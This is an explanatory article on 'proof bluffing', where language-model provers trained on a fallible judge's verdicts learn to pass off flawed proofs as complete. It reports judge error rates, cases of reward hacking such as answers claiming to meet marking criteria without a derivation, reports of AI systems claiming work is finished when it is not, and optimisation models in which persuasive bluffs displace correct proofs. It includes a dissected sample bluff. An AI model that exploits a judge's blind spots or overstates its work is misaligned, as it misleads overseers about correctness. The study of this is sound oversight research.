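# Mathematical Proof Bluffing as a Testbed for Persuasion and Correctness under Oversight

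## Informal proofs and the judges who grade them

Proof bluffing means that a language model presents a flawed or incomplete mathematical proof as a complete one. Developers increasingly train models on the verdicts of a judge, which may be a person or another model, and judges make mistakes. A model trained this way can earn its reward by proving the theorem or by writing something that only looks like a proof. Some AI safety researchers treat this as a small, well-defined version of a general worry that training on approval favours convincing outputs over true ones.

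In an early test, *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had experts grade several reasoning models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. No model scored above 30%, and most scored below 5%. Models improved quickly, and by November of the same year Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that their model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, with experts assessing the proofs. They also found that human grading took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler, so stronger models do not make checking easier.

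From here on, the prover is the model that writes the proof, and the judge is the person or model whose verdict determines reward or acceptance.

### Informal and formal proofs

An informal proof is a mathematical argument written in ordinary language and notation for a reader to check. Almost all proofs in textbooks, exams and journals are informal. The writer gives the main steps and leaves out those a competent reader can supply. *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States* (2025) describes it as normal for informal proofs to skip minor implications that seem self-evident.

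A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. In Lean, a small piece of trusted code called the kernel does the checking, as *MechMath* (2026) explains, and good prose has no effect on it. Formal proofs take more work to write because even "obvious" steps must be written out. *Capturing properties of planar diagrams in Lean proof assistant software* (2025) says that simple proofs become long and tedious in Lean, but adds that the steps mathematicians omit from papers can hide subtle mistakes for years or decades.

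Why not accept only formal proofs, then? One reason is that models have found them harder to write. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, compared the two on problems from the Putnam. The best general-purpose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved almost 83% of them informally, while the best formal model in their main comparison solved under 19%. (A private system that worked in many steps had reached 50%, and all of these are 2025 figures in a fast-moving field.)

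The other obstacle is translation into Lean. Lean can certify the translated proof, but someone still has to establish that it makes the same argument as the original. *LeanSide* (2026) discusses this as the problem of faithfulness, which includes the risk that a translator silently repairs the argument, so that Lean certifies a different proof from the one that was written.

### A right answer with a bad proof

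A program that only compares the last line with an answer key would give full marks to an invalid calculation that happens to reach the right answer. For example, striking out the 6s in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but striking out the 3s in 13/39 leaves 1/9, and the right value is 1/3.

This is one of two reasons Shao and colleagues give for abandoning answer checking when they train a prover. The other is that a problem beginning "prove that" often has no answer to compare, because the conclusion is given and the task is to prove it.

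Models can reach the right answer with a bad argument. Dekoninck and colleagues had people read the reasoning in model solutions to recent competition problems that had correct final answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy when a valid proof was also required, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%, though the two had scored about equally on answers alone. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, list the usual faults: assuming the thing to be proved, testing a few small cases instead of giving an argument, adding assumptions to the problem, and inventing plausible-sounding theorems.

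### A short bluff

Take the theorem that *x* + 1/*x* is at least 2 for every positive number *x*. Here is a proof of it.

> When *x* = 1, both terms equal 1 and the sum is 2. As *x* moves away from 1, one term rises above 1 and the other falls below it. The rising term gains more than the falling term loses, so the sum is never less than 2, with equality only at *x* = 1.

The theorem and every sentence in the proof are true, but the fourth sentence only restates the theorem without justifying it. For *x* greater than 1, the rising term gains *x* − 1 and the falling term loses 1 − 1/*x*. The claim that the gain exceeds the loss means *x* − 1 > 1 − 1/*x*, which rearranges to the theorem, *x* + 1/*x* > 2.

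Swapping in a false theorem exposes the gap. The same five sentences read just as smoothly with *x*² + 1/*x* in place of *x* + 1/*x*, but at *x* = 0.8 the new sum is 0.64 + 1.25 = 1.89, which is less than 2. A real proof of the original theorem needs only one line of algebra, since *x* + 1/*x* − 2 equals (*x* − 1)²/*x*, which is never negative when *x* is positive.

In the false version, everything after the bad sentence still follows from it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) makes the general point that a single wrong intermediate claim can make a whole argument unsound while the other steps remain valid, with no visible sign of the error. In a proof of several pages, the reader has to find that one sentence among hundreds.

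An honest error is a bad step that its writer believes is sound. A bluff is a flawed or incomplete proof presented as complete, whether or not the model could have recognised the flaw. A lie is a bluff whose writer knows the proof fails. A proof presented as complete is therefore a bluff even if its only flaw is an honest error. The five sentences above are a bluff whoever wrote them, but calling them a lie would require separate evidence that the writer knew the proof failed.

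Failed proofs in 2025 were usually bluffs in this broad sense. Dekoninck and colleagues examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions. Only 114 included a statement that the model had not solved the problem, and 109 of those came from o3.

### One round of training

Human experts would take too long to grade every proof during training, so developers use model judges, which read a proof and return a score or a verdict. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that checking about 20,000 proofs by hand would take at least 1,200 hours, or about 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, experts would need about 60 hours to grade a single training batch of 1,024 proofs in the system described below, and training needs many batches.

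*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for a small open prover, which illustrates how a round works. Each round starts with a problem from a pool of about 5,000 olympiad-style problems. Gemini 3 Pro wrote a 7-point marking scheme for each problem in advance. The scheme assigns points to intermediate results, lists claims that earn nothing, and specifies some deductions. The prover writes 16 separate attempts at the problem. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reads each attempt alongside the marking scheme and scores it from 0 to 7. The team chose this judge partly for its speed, after finding that it performed nearly as well as a much larger model from the same family.

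The last step is the update. The method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each proof with the others written for the same problem. If *r* is a proof's score, *m* the mean score of the group and *s* its standard deviation, then in the standard version the proof's advantage is

*A* = (*r* − *m*) / *s*

After each batch, training adjusts the prover to make text with a positive advantage more likely and text with a negative advantage less likely.

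Suppose a group had only four proofs, with scores of 7, 6, 2 and 1. The mean is 4, so before the division the advantages are +3, +2, −2 and −3. Now suppose the 6 went to a bluff that the judge missed, and the 2 went to an unfinished attempt in which the model stated plainly where it got stuck. The update makes the bluff more likely and the candid attempt less likely, because the formula depends only on the scores, not on whether the proofs are correct.

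Other developers design their judges differently. Shao and colleagues use a judge that gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. They first trained it to match scores from mathematical experts, and it grades without a reference solution.

### How often the judge is wrong

A judge can fail in two directions, and one accuracy figure hides which. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct proofs that the judge accepts. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed proofs that it accepts. (Names vary in the literature. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, call the acceptance of a flawed proof a false negative, where many others would call it a false positive.)

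In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) used three inexpensive open models to judge 1,000 olympiad proofs that human experts had already graded. The experts had passed 341 of the proofs, with scores of 6 or 7 out of 7, and failed the other 659. The table shows the counts for one of the three models alone, then for two ways of combining all three.

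| Judge | Correct proofs accepted (of 341) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 659) | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B alone | 325 | 183 | 95.3% | 27.8% |
| At least two of three models accept | 311 | 107 | 91.2% | 16.2% |
| All three models accept | 265 | 45 | 77.7% | 6.8% |

A stricter rule accepts fewer bluffs but also rejects more correct proofs. Even under the strictest rule, the experts had failed about one in seven of the accepted proofs. On harder problems, a smaller share of the submitted proofs is correct, so if the rule accepted bluffs and rejected correct proofs at the same rates, a larger share of the accepted proofs would be wrong.

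The 45 false acceptances are less serious than they sound, because human graders had given 32 of them a 4 or a 5. Grayzel's judges could only answer 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to round the score of a mostly correct proof with a gap up or down. The rates also depend as much on the set of proofs as on the judge. On a second benchmark, Gemma's false acceptance rate is about 8%, and Gemma goes from the weakest of the three judges to the strongest. Nobody had trained the provers against these judges, and such training can change both rates.

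Human graders also make mistakes. When two of Dekoninck and colleagues' experts graded the same proof, they agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their mistakes were independent. GPT-5 reached 90.8% accuracy on the same corpus with five votes per proof, and Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that models judge proofs at human level.

That conclusion looks too generous. Mahdavi and colleagues trained a tiny classifier on numerical summaries of the same problems and proofs. It could not follow an argument, yet it scored 75% on the test set, where rejecting everything would have scored 64%. So a fair part of a judge's apparent skill on this test set could come from surface features, such as models often getting geometry wrong. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues ran a more demanding test. They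 planted errors in correct olympiad solutions and asked 20 models to grade the results from 0 to 7. Two human graders agreed with each other more closely than any of the models agreed with the human grades.

Naik and colleagues read through cases where the judge missed a flaw and found two patterns. Sometimes the judge repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it. At other times it made up the missing justification itself and passed the proof as though the prover had supplied it. The bluff about *x* + 1/*x* invites the second mistake, because any capable judge can fill in the missing line of algebra.

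### Pressure on the judge

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training or selection shifts outputs towards what the judge rewards. Picking the best of eight proofs applies far less of it than thousands of training updates. Pressure matters most where the judge has a systematic error, meaning that it reliably misgrades one kind of flawed proof, because training can lead the model to produce that kind repeatedly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a minimal example in which the model must produce twelve digits but the automatic checker reads only the last two, so a wrong answer with the right ending earns the same reward as a correct one.

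Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model being trained on school word problems began to fill its answers with stray brackets and HTML tags. The small judge was given the correct answer, yet its scores rose sharply while accuracy on test problems peaked early. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a case closer to bluffing, in which responses increasingly included claims that they met the marking criteria even when the derivation was missing, and the judge could still give them high scores. However, an experienced evaluator who read a sample of QED-Nano's proofs found no clear evidence of hacking against the Gemini 3 Pro grader that scored the finished model.

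Scalable oversight research looks for ways a weaker judge can reliably supervise a more capable system. QED-Nano's training is an easier case, because the judge is larger than the prover and has a marking scheme. Legibility, meaning how easily a given judge can check an argument, matters more as those advantages disappear. The same evaluator found that another prover, Nomos-1, wrote concisely, which could read elegantly but made hidden mistakes harder to detect.

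It is unclear how much accuracy a judge loses without a reference solution, which open problems don't have. Grayzel's cheap judges had reference solutions and mostly matched the expensive models, while the smaller judges that Naik and colleagues tested without them trailed larger ones by up to about 10%. But when Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges the official solutions, accuracy barely changed.

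## Why proof grading is offered as a small model of oversight

Five premises make up the case for studying oversight through proofs.

1. The developer wants correct proofs.
2. Training rewards the prover for a judge's verdict, which is only a stand-in for correctness.
3. The judge accepts some flawed proofs.
4. The prover can learn which kinds of flawed proof the judge accepts.
5. The same thing happens, with other outputs in place of proofs, wherever a weaker judge supervises a more capable system.

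If all five are right, researchers can use proof training to measure how far approval diverges from truth, and to test remedies, while they can still tell which outputs are bad.

Only the first premise depends much on the subject being mathematics. Whether a theorem is true doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and, with some complications, neither does whether an argument establishes it. The standard for good career advice or a promising research plan is much vaguer. But rewarding a model for a judge's verdict is a common way to train chatbots, and judges make mistakes in every field, though the mistakes are easier to count in mathematics.

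Whether a prover learns to bluff depends on how hard the problems are as well as on the judge. Gemma-4-31B, one of the judges Grayzel tested, accepted 95.3% of correct proofs and 27.8% of flawed ones. Suppose a prover can solve a problem one time in ten. If it admits failure the other nine times and gets no reward for doing so, this judge accepts 9.5% of its attempts. If it instead presents a flawed proof as complete those nine times, the judge accepts 34.5%, and nearly three quarters of the accepted proofs are bluffs. On a problem the prover solves nine times in ten, bluffing on the remaining attempts only raises acceptance from 85.8% to 88.6%. So bluffing helps the prover mostly on problems at or beyond the limit of its ability.

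The fifth premise is an analogy, and results about proofs can't establish it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some suggestive evidence. It describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. This behaviour looks a lot like bluffing, but the evidence is one user's account of working with these systems, and it doesn't show that training on approval caused the behaviour.

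### Sandwiching

The general idea is older than the current wave of proof training. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed that researchers practise aligning models that already outperform some group of people at some task. Her main example was medical advice from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The model had absorbed so much about symptoms and remedies that it could perhaps give better advice than strangers on Reddit. But it would be hard to get it to do so, especially if the people training it knew less medicine than it did. She called this a "microcosm" of the long-term alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to use their abilities for what people want even when those people can't fully check the work.

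Cotra set aside the game of Go because the result of each game is an exact training signal. AlphaGo Zero plays better than any human and makes moves that top players might not recognise as good, but nobody has to judge those moves. The same reasoning excludes maths problems with an answer key and formal proofs, which Lean's kernel can check, but not informal proofs, which someone has to read. This application to mathematics is an inference. Cotra's own examples are short programs, questions about economics or physics, and translation between English and French.

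She used those examples to illustrate what she called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task where the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group tries to get good work out of the model without help from the more capable group, whose judgements serve as the standard. In a version for proofs, undergraduates or a small model might judge a strong prover's work, with professional mathematicians providing the standard.

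One of Cotra's conditions is that the training procedure shouldn't rely on the researchers' knowledge of the subject in a way that wouldn't carry over to other subjects. Translating every proof into Lean might work very well against bluffing, but it would teach us very little about supervising medical advice. In a sandwiching experiment, the judge must therefore grade proofs without Lean, which the experimenter uses to measure the outcome.

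*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned sandwiching into an experimental design. Non-experts work with the model until they are confident that it does the task well. Experts then assess the result, and the researchers revise the oversight method and try again. The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, without expert correction, because one day there may be no experts who know better than the model.

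In their first, simplified experiment, participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and others concerned a story of about 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to consult. People with the chatbot scored about 10 percentage points higher than the chatbot alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The samples were small, with 100 questions and four participants per task. The team had also excluded one participant from each task who did better unaided than the model's best result.

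For the question of bluffing, the more important simplification is that nobody trained the chatbot against the participants. It made the mistakes it would have made anyway, and a careful person can catch some of those by asking again and comparing the answers. A model rewarded for thousands of answers that those same people accepted could be much harder to catch. The experiment also used an answer key in place of the experts. Proof training can include both the training against an overseer and the experts, since developers do train provers against judges and somebody has to read the resulting proofs.

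Cotra concedes that her proposed sandwiching projects aren't designed to uncover a model that behaves well during training in order to act differently later. She answers that a good share of the risk comes from more mundane failures, including rewards that don't capture what people wanted. Proof bluffing is one of those mundane failures, so studying it has the same limit. A prover that never bluffed its judge could still act differently after training.

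### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Cotra called tasks such as giving health advice "fuzzy", and researchers now often contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones. Authors define "fuzzy" differently, so whether proof grading counts as fuzzy depends on the definition.

In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the alignment researcher Jan Leike asked how to supervise a yes-or-no judgement when the true label exists but is usually unavailable. His examples include whether a statement is true and whether an AI agent harmed someone over a long series of actions. Elsewhere he gives coding competitions as an example of a crisp task, because their solutions are easy to verify. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in alignment research itself. They argue that AI agents doing this research could produce compelling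 but badly misleading safety assessments even if no agent were trying to sabotage the work.

| Source | What makes a task fuzzy | Does grading informal proofs qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No simple algorithm provides an adequate training signal | Yes, except where Lean can do the checking |
| Leike | True labels are usually unavailable, and there may be no single correct answer | Partly: labels are costly, but most proofs have a correct verdict |
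| Bowkis and colleagues | There are no clear criteria, and human judgement is systematically flawed | Partly: judges err, but the criteria are fairly clear |

A task can be hard to judge because nobody is sure what success looks like, or because success is clear enough but takes a lot of work to check. Proof grading is mostly hard for the second reason. That makes it a cleaner experiment than grading research plans, but it mostly leaves out the first difficulty, which is part of what worries Bowkis and colleagues.

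Leike used mathematics in his talk for convenience. In one experiment, his team at OpenAI trained models to write solutions that a smaller model could check. They used school word problems because the answers were known. He called these problems very easy and wanted to draw a lesson about supervision in general. He didn't claim that research proofs resemble other fuzzy work.

A later remark of his supports a better argument for proofs, though he doesn't make it himself. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, reports that his team at Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on hard fuzzy tasks without much progress. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they had labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a judge reason have nothing to improve. Proof grading could be a labelled task that does benefit, since experts can label proofs and finding a subtle flaw surely takes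 reasoning. The proofs would have to be the right ones, however, because Mahdavi and colleagues showed that on some sets surface features alone partly predict the verdict.

A commenter on the same post gives a reason to expect proofs to be an easy case. People have always written up proofs for one another, the commenter points out, so models have many human examples of how a proof relates to its explanation in words. The commenter expects these examples to become a weaker guide as models move past what humans can do. If so, a judge that copes with proofs of familiar theorems might do worse on new ones, and experiments on contest problems would not show the decline.

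### What the experiment has to provide

A useful testbed needs a judge weaker than the prover, real optimisation pressure, room for the prover to persuade the judge, measurement that researchers can afford, and a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the judge. Proofs can meet all of these requirements, but the usual way of training a prover doesn't by default.

Developers are more likely to break the weak-judge condition than any other, because they want good provers and therefore pick good judges. We could learn little about weak oversight from a low rate of bluffing in training like QED-Nano's, where the judge had the advantage. Researchers can instead give the prover the advantage by pairing a large prover with a small judge and withholding the reference solution, but a small model may not fail in the way a person would. Leike raises this concern about experiments in which small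 models supervise large ones, and describes the comparison with human supervisors as reasoning by analogy, since people differ from small models.

Many proposals for scalable oversight assume that evaluating work is easier than producing it, so a judge can be weaker than the system it oversees. Mathematics suits this assumption well, because a reader who could never have found a proof can often check it line by line. But the advantage shrinks as proofs get longer and harder, which limits how much weaker the judge can be.

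Proofs have a clear advantage over the experiment by Bowman and colleagues when it comes to optimisation pressure. Developers already run thousands of training updates against proof judges for commercial and scientific reasons, so researchers don't have to invent an incentive to mislead. The resulting provers are also strong enough to be worth studying.

Because the proofs are written in ordinary language, a prover can try to persuade the grader by being vague at the difficult step or by claiming to have met the marking criteria. This is a narrow kind of persuasion, since a prover can't easily win over a grader with a moving story or a selective choice of facts about the world.

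Checking every training proof by hand is impractical, but an experimenter only needs samples. Grading 200 proofs at each of ten points during training would take experts 120 hours, at the 3.6 minutes per proof that Yang and colleagues estimated. Harder proofs would take longer, but a research group could pay for the grading. It also does no harm if an experimental judge accepts a bad proof. By contrast, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that some alignment tasks may have no reasonably safe way of learning from outcomes.

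Another way to reduce the need for experts is to damage a solution on purpose. The experimenter then knows, without grading the original, that the damaged version is probably worse. Leike proposes this for fuzzy tasks and calls the altered outputs "tampers". Ospanov and colleagues did much the same by planting errors in olympiad solutions.

Leike adds that it is hard to make planted flaws look natural, and an experiment he describes gives some reason for caution. His team trained a model to criticise code into which people had inserted bugs, and the trained critic missed fewer bugs of that kind. But when people used the critic to help them tell working programs from failing ones written by a model, they did only slightly better on average than people without it, and the difference was within the noise. The problem may be worse for proofs, because a person who plants an error chooses something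 plausible, whereas training a model against a judge produces whatever errors that particular judge overlooks.

Experimenters also need to determine whether a proof is actually correct. If someone can translate it faithfully into Lean, Lean's kernel can check it independently of the training judge. Otherwise, experimenters rely on human experts, who are more reliable than the training judge but still make errors. Either way, the measurement depends on there being a fact about whether the proof is correct.

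### What makes an informal proof correct

One can object that there is no fact, independent of the judges, about whether a proof is correct. Informal proofs leave gaps, and communities of mathematicians decide which gaps are acceptable. On this view, "correct" would just mean "accepted by the right people". A bluff would then be a proof that one audience accepts and another rejects, and the testbed would compare two judges without checking either against the truth.

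Taken literally, the view conflicts with the history of mathematics. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians accepted it until Percy Heawood found a mistake in 1890. Hardly anyone would say that the proof was correct in 1889 and became incorrect a year later. Acceptance is therefore fallible evidence that a proof is correct.

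The main rival view ties correctness to formal proof. *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* (Hamami, 2022) calls it the standard view. On this view, an informal proof is rigorous if and only if a mathematician could routinely translate it into a formal proof. Kempe's proof fails this test in 1879 as well as in 1890, because a false step can't be translated into a formal proof. The definition is attractive for a testbed because it supplies a standard that stays the same when a judge's verdict changes.

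But whether a proof counts as rigorous depends on what "routinely" means. If a translator supplied the line of algebra missing from the bluff about *x* + 1/*x*, its five sentences would count as rigorous even though they lack the one idea the theorem needs. To avoid that, the translator must add only routine steps, and someone has to specify for whom they are routine. A professional would fill in that line without noticing, but a pupil sitting an exam on inequalities is being tested on exactly that line.

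Tanswell (2015), in *A Problem with the Dependence of Informal Proofs on Formal Proofs*, raises the related problem that a single informal proof corresponds to many different formal ones, so it is unclear which of them is supposed to make it correct. For example, one formaliser could complete the same bluff with that line of algebra, and another could use calculus to show that the sum falls until *x* = 1 and rises afterwards. The bluff specifies neither method, so it fits both completions equally well.

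De Toffoli (2021), in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics*, introduces the term "simil-proof" for an argument that people have checked and accepted as a proof, and that broadly meets the standards of the community it addresses. A simil-proof may contain an unnoticed error, so it is a genuine proof only if it is also correct. Kempe's argument fits her description of a simil-proof that wasn't a proof. De Toffoli holds that mathematicians can be justified in believing a result from a simil-proof, even a faulty one, because mathematical practice lets the community find and correct its mistakes.

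Her distinction fits the training problem well, although her subject is human mathematics. The developer wants a proof, but rewarding a judge's acceptance rewards something close to a simil-proof. The distinction also suggests why optimisation could do damage that ordinary human error doesn't. When a mathematician tries to get an argument right and careful readers find no fault, their acceptance is good evidence that the argument is correct, partly because the author wasn't searching for mistakes those readers would miss. Training on acceptance can amount to such a search. The proofs may meet the community's standards as well as before, but meeting them would then be weaker evidence of truth.

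De Toffoli also requires a proof to be shareable, meaning that people with suitable training could grasp it from its presentation. Tymoczko (1979), in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*, described a similar requirement, writing that mathematicians had traditionally expected to be able to survey the whole argument. He argued that they changed the concept of proof when they accepted Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem, in which a computer went through far more cases than a person could check by hand.

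Suppose a prover writes a correct argument that no trained reader can follow. If a proof only needs to be formalisable, a judge that rejects the argument has made a mistake, and its true acceptance rate falls. If a proof must be intelligible, the judge was right. The false acceptance rate depends less on which view is right, because an argument with a false step fails on both. Experimenters should therefore record correctness and legibility separately, and they can be more confident in claims about how many bluffs a judge accepts than in claims about how many good proofs it rejects.

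Whether a proof is correct is therefore still well-defined in many cases. If a theorem is false, every supposed proof of it is flawed, no matter how persuasive it is or how strict one is about gaps. Experimenters can give the prover statements they know to be false and count how many "proofs" the judge accepts, without anyone having to rule on matters of style. The case is nearly as clear when the theorem is true but an intermediate claim is false, because a counterexample to the claim shows that the proof is flawed, provided the argument depends on that claim.

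The definition does not settle whether an omitted step makes a proof incomplete, because that depends on the intended reader. The experimenter therefore has to choose a standard, usually a marking scheme. The share of olympiad proofs whose grade is open to dispute seems fairly small, since Dekoninck and colleagues' experts mostly agreed, and some of their disagreements must have come from one of them overlooking an error. The share could be larger in research mathematics, which has no shared marking scheme and where fields differ on what counts as routine.

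This limits how precisely anyone can interpret a bluffing rate. A difference of a few points between two studies may only mean that one set of graders was stricter about omitted steps. Within a single study, if the same graders apply the same scheme to proofs from every stage of training, without knowing which stage each came from, a large rise in flawed proofs that the judge accepts is hard to attribute to disagreement about what a proof is.

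## What optimising for a judge's approval does to the share of correct proofs

Training against a fallible judge can make a prover better or worse, depending on which outputs the judge accepts and how far training goes. A simple mathematical model of this divides the prover's outputs on a single problem into kinds, such as correct proofs and flawed ones, each with its own share of the outputs and its own acceptance rate. Training changes the shares, but the acceptance rates stay fixed.

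### Correct proofs against flawed ones

Suppose first that there are only two kinds of proof, correct and flawed. Let *c* be the share of correct proofs, *t* the true acceptance rate and *f* the false acceptance rate. If the judge gives 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a correct proof scores *t* on average and a flawed one scores *f*. The group mean in GRPO's advantage formula cancels when we compare the two kinds, so in a large group the average advantage of a correct proof exceeds that of a flawed one by (*t* − *f*) / *s*, where *s* is again the standard deviation of the group's scores.

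Because training favours outputs with a higher advantage, the share of correct proofs rises exactly when the true acceptance rate is higher than the false one. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for an idealised GRPO with very small steps, where *c* changes at the rate

*η* × (*t* − *f*) / *s* × *c*²(1 − *c*)²

and *η* is the step size. Everything except *t* − *f* is positive as long as the prover writes some proofs of each kind, so the sign of *t* − *f* decides the direction. Statisticians call this difference Youden's index.

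Even a judge that accepts 60% of correct proofs and 50% of flawed ones meets this condition. In Grayzel's test, when Gemma judged alone, the gap between these two acceptance rates was 67.5 percentage points. Requiring two of the three models to accept raised the gap to 75.0, and requiring all three lowered it to 70.9. By this measure the majority rule gives the best training signal, even though the unanimous rule accepts fewer bluffs.

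However, *f* is an average over the flawed proofs the prover currently writes, so it can change when training changes the mix of those proofs, even if the judge stays the same. Rad and colleagues note that both rates can drift and that their equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment. To see where training ends up, we have to consider different kinds of flawed proofs separately.

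### A bluff the judge prefers to a proof

Suppose most flawed proofs are ordinary ones that the judge usually catches, and a few are persuasive ones that exploit a systematic error. We also need a formula for the effect of a lot of training. A standard approach is to maximise the average acceptance rate minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the sum over all kinds of

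new share × log(new share / old share).

If the penalty has weight 1/*β*, then at the best set of shares nothing is gained by moving a little probability from one kind to another. That means

acceptance rate − (1/*β*) × log(new share / old share)

has the same value for every kind. Rearranging gives

new share = old share × exp(*β* × acceptance rate) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the shares add up to 1. The number *β* is the optimisation pressure. Rad and colleagues give the same formula for a single penalised training step. Repeated steps multiply the exponentials together, so *β* also grows as training continues.

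In an invented example, 20% of outputs at the start are correct proofs, 79% are ordinary flawed proofs and 1% are persuasive flawed proofs. The judge accepts 90% of the correct proofs, 5% of the ordinary flawed ones and 95% of the persuasive flawed ones.

| Pressure *β* | Correct | Ordinary flawed | Persuasive flawed | Judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.004 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
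| 60 | 0.50 | about 0 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.12 | about 0 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

At *β* = 8, for example, multiplying each of the three old shares by its exponential gives about 268, 1.2 and 20. Correct proofs therefore make up 268 of the total 289, or 93%.

Acceptance rises all the way down the table, but the share of correct proofs rises and then falls sharply. The formula implies that a kind of proof gains share exactly when its acceptance rate is above the current average. Correct proofs are accepted at a rate of 0.90, far above the initial average of 0.23, so their share grows at first. The average reaches 0.90 when *β* is almost exactly 8, and from then on their share shrinks.

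The two-kind condition was right at every moment, but it would have misled anyone who measured the rates only once, before training. The false acceptance rate starts at about 6%, which looks very good against a true acceptance rate of 90%. By *β* = 8 it reaches 90%, because nearly all the remaining flawed proofs are persuasive.

The decline is slow because the judge only slightly prefers the bluff. Persuasive bluffs start out 20 times rarer than correct proofs, and their ratio to correct proofs grows by a factor of exp(0.05*β*), so the two are equally common at *β* = 60. If the judge accepted bluffs at 0.91 instead of 0.95, they would not be equally common until *β* = 300. At exactly 0.90, bluffs would stay 20 times rarer, and the correct share would settle at about 95%. Below 0.90, the correct share would approach 100%.

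So in this model, optimising for the judge's approval does lasting harm on a problem the prover can solve only if the judge accepts some kind of flawed proof more often than correct ones. Such a bluff has to exceed the true acceptance rate, which is lower for strict judges. Grayzel's unanimous rule accepted only 77.7% of correct proofs, so a kind of bluff that all three models accepted 80% of the time would eventually displace correct proofs.

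Selecting outputs without training on them is safer here. If someone draws outputs from the untrained prover until the judge accepts one, that output is correct 79% of the time, however many attempts it takes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an earlier result of this type for computer programs, where false acceptances limit the accuracy that resampling can reach, even with more computing power. More resampling doesn't make the accepted outputs any less accurate, either. Training can move accuracy above or below this level, because each round starts from the outputs that the last round favoured.

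### Problems the prover cannot solve

Now take a problem for which the prover never writes a correct proof. Suppose 99% of its outputs are ordinary flawed proofs and 1% are persuasive bluffs, with the same acceptance rates as before. At *β* = 8, about 93% of the outputs are persuasive bluffs, and the judge's acceptance rate has risen from 6% to 89%.

On the solvable problem, the same optimisation raised the judge's acceptance rate from 23% to 90%. A developer who watched only the judge's verdicts would see similar improvement on both problems, even though 93% of the outputs are now correct on the solvable problem and none are on the other.

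The unsolvable problem has no correct proofs, so a persuasive bluff only needs to do better than other flawed proofs. Even if the judge were much harder to fool and accepted persuasive bluffs just 30% of the time, they would make up 60% of the outputs on this problem by *β* = 20. On the solvable problem, fewer than one output in a million would be flawed at the same *β*. A judge that is good enough to train a prover on problems the prover can solve can therefore still teach it to bluff on the others.

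More training can't raise a share that starts at zero, because the formula multiplies the old share. Rad and colleagues find the same limit in GRPO. GRPO can strengthen ways of solving a problem that the model already has, but in their analysis it can't create one that the model never samples.

For much of training, a very hard problem also behaves like an impossible one. Suppose a prover finds a correct proof once in a thousand attempts and writes a persuasive bluff once in a hundred. With 16 attempts per problem, as in QED-Nano's training, about 1.6% of groups contain a correct proof and about 15% contain the bluff. Even if the judge slightly prefers the proof, accepting it at a rate of 0.90 and the bluff at 0.85, the proof doesn't become as likely as the bluff until *β* = 46.

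Developers can't simply avoid hard problems, since a prover learns little from ones it always solves. (A reward for admitting failure would change the calculation by giving the prover another output to fall back on.)

### Random and systematic errors

In the worked example, the judge's errors depended on the kind of flawed proof. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) define an error as random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct, and as systematic if it also depends on other features of the problem or output, such as whether the proof contains a certain word. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) adds that a systematic false acceptance is exploitable when the model can produce the triggering feature often enough for training to reinforce it.

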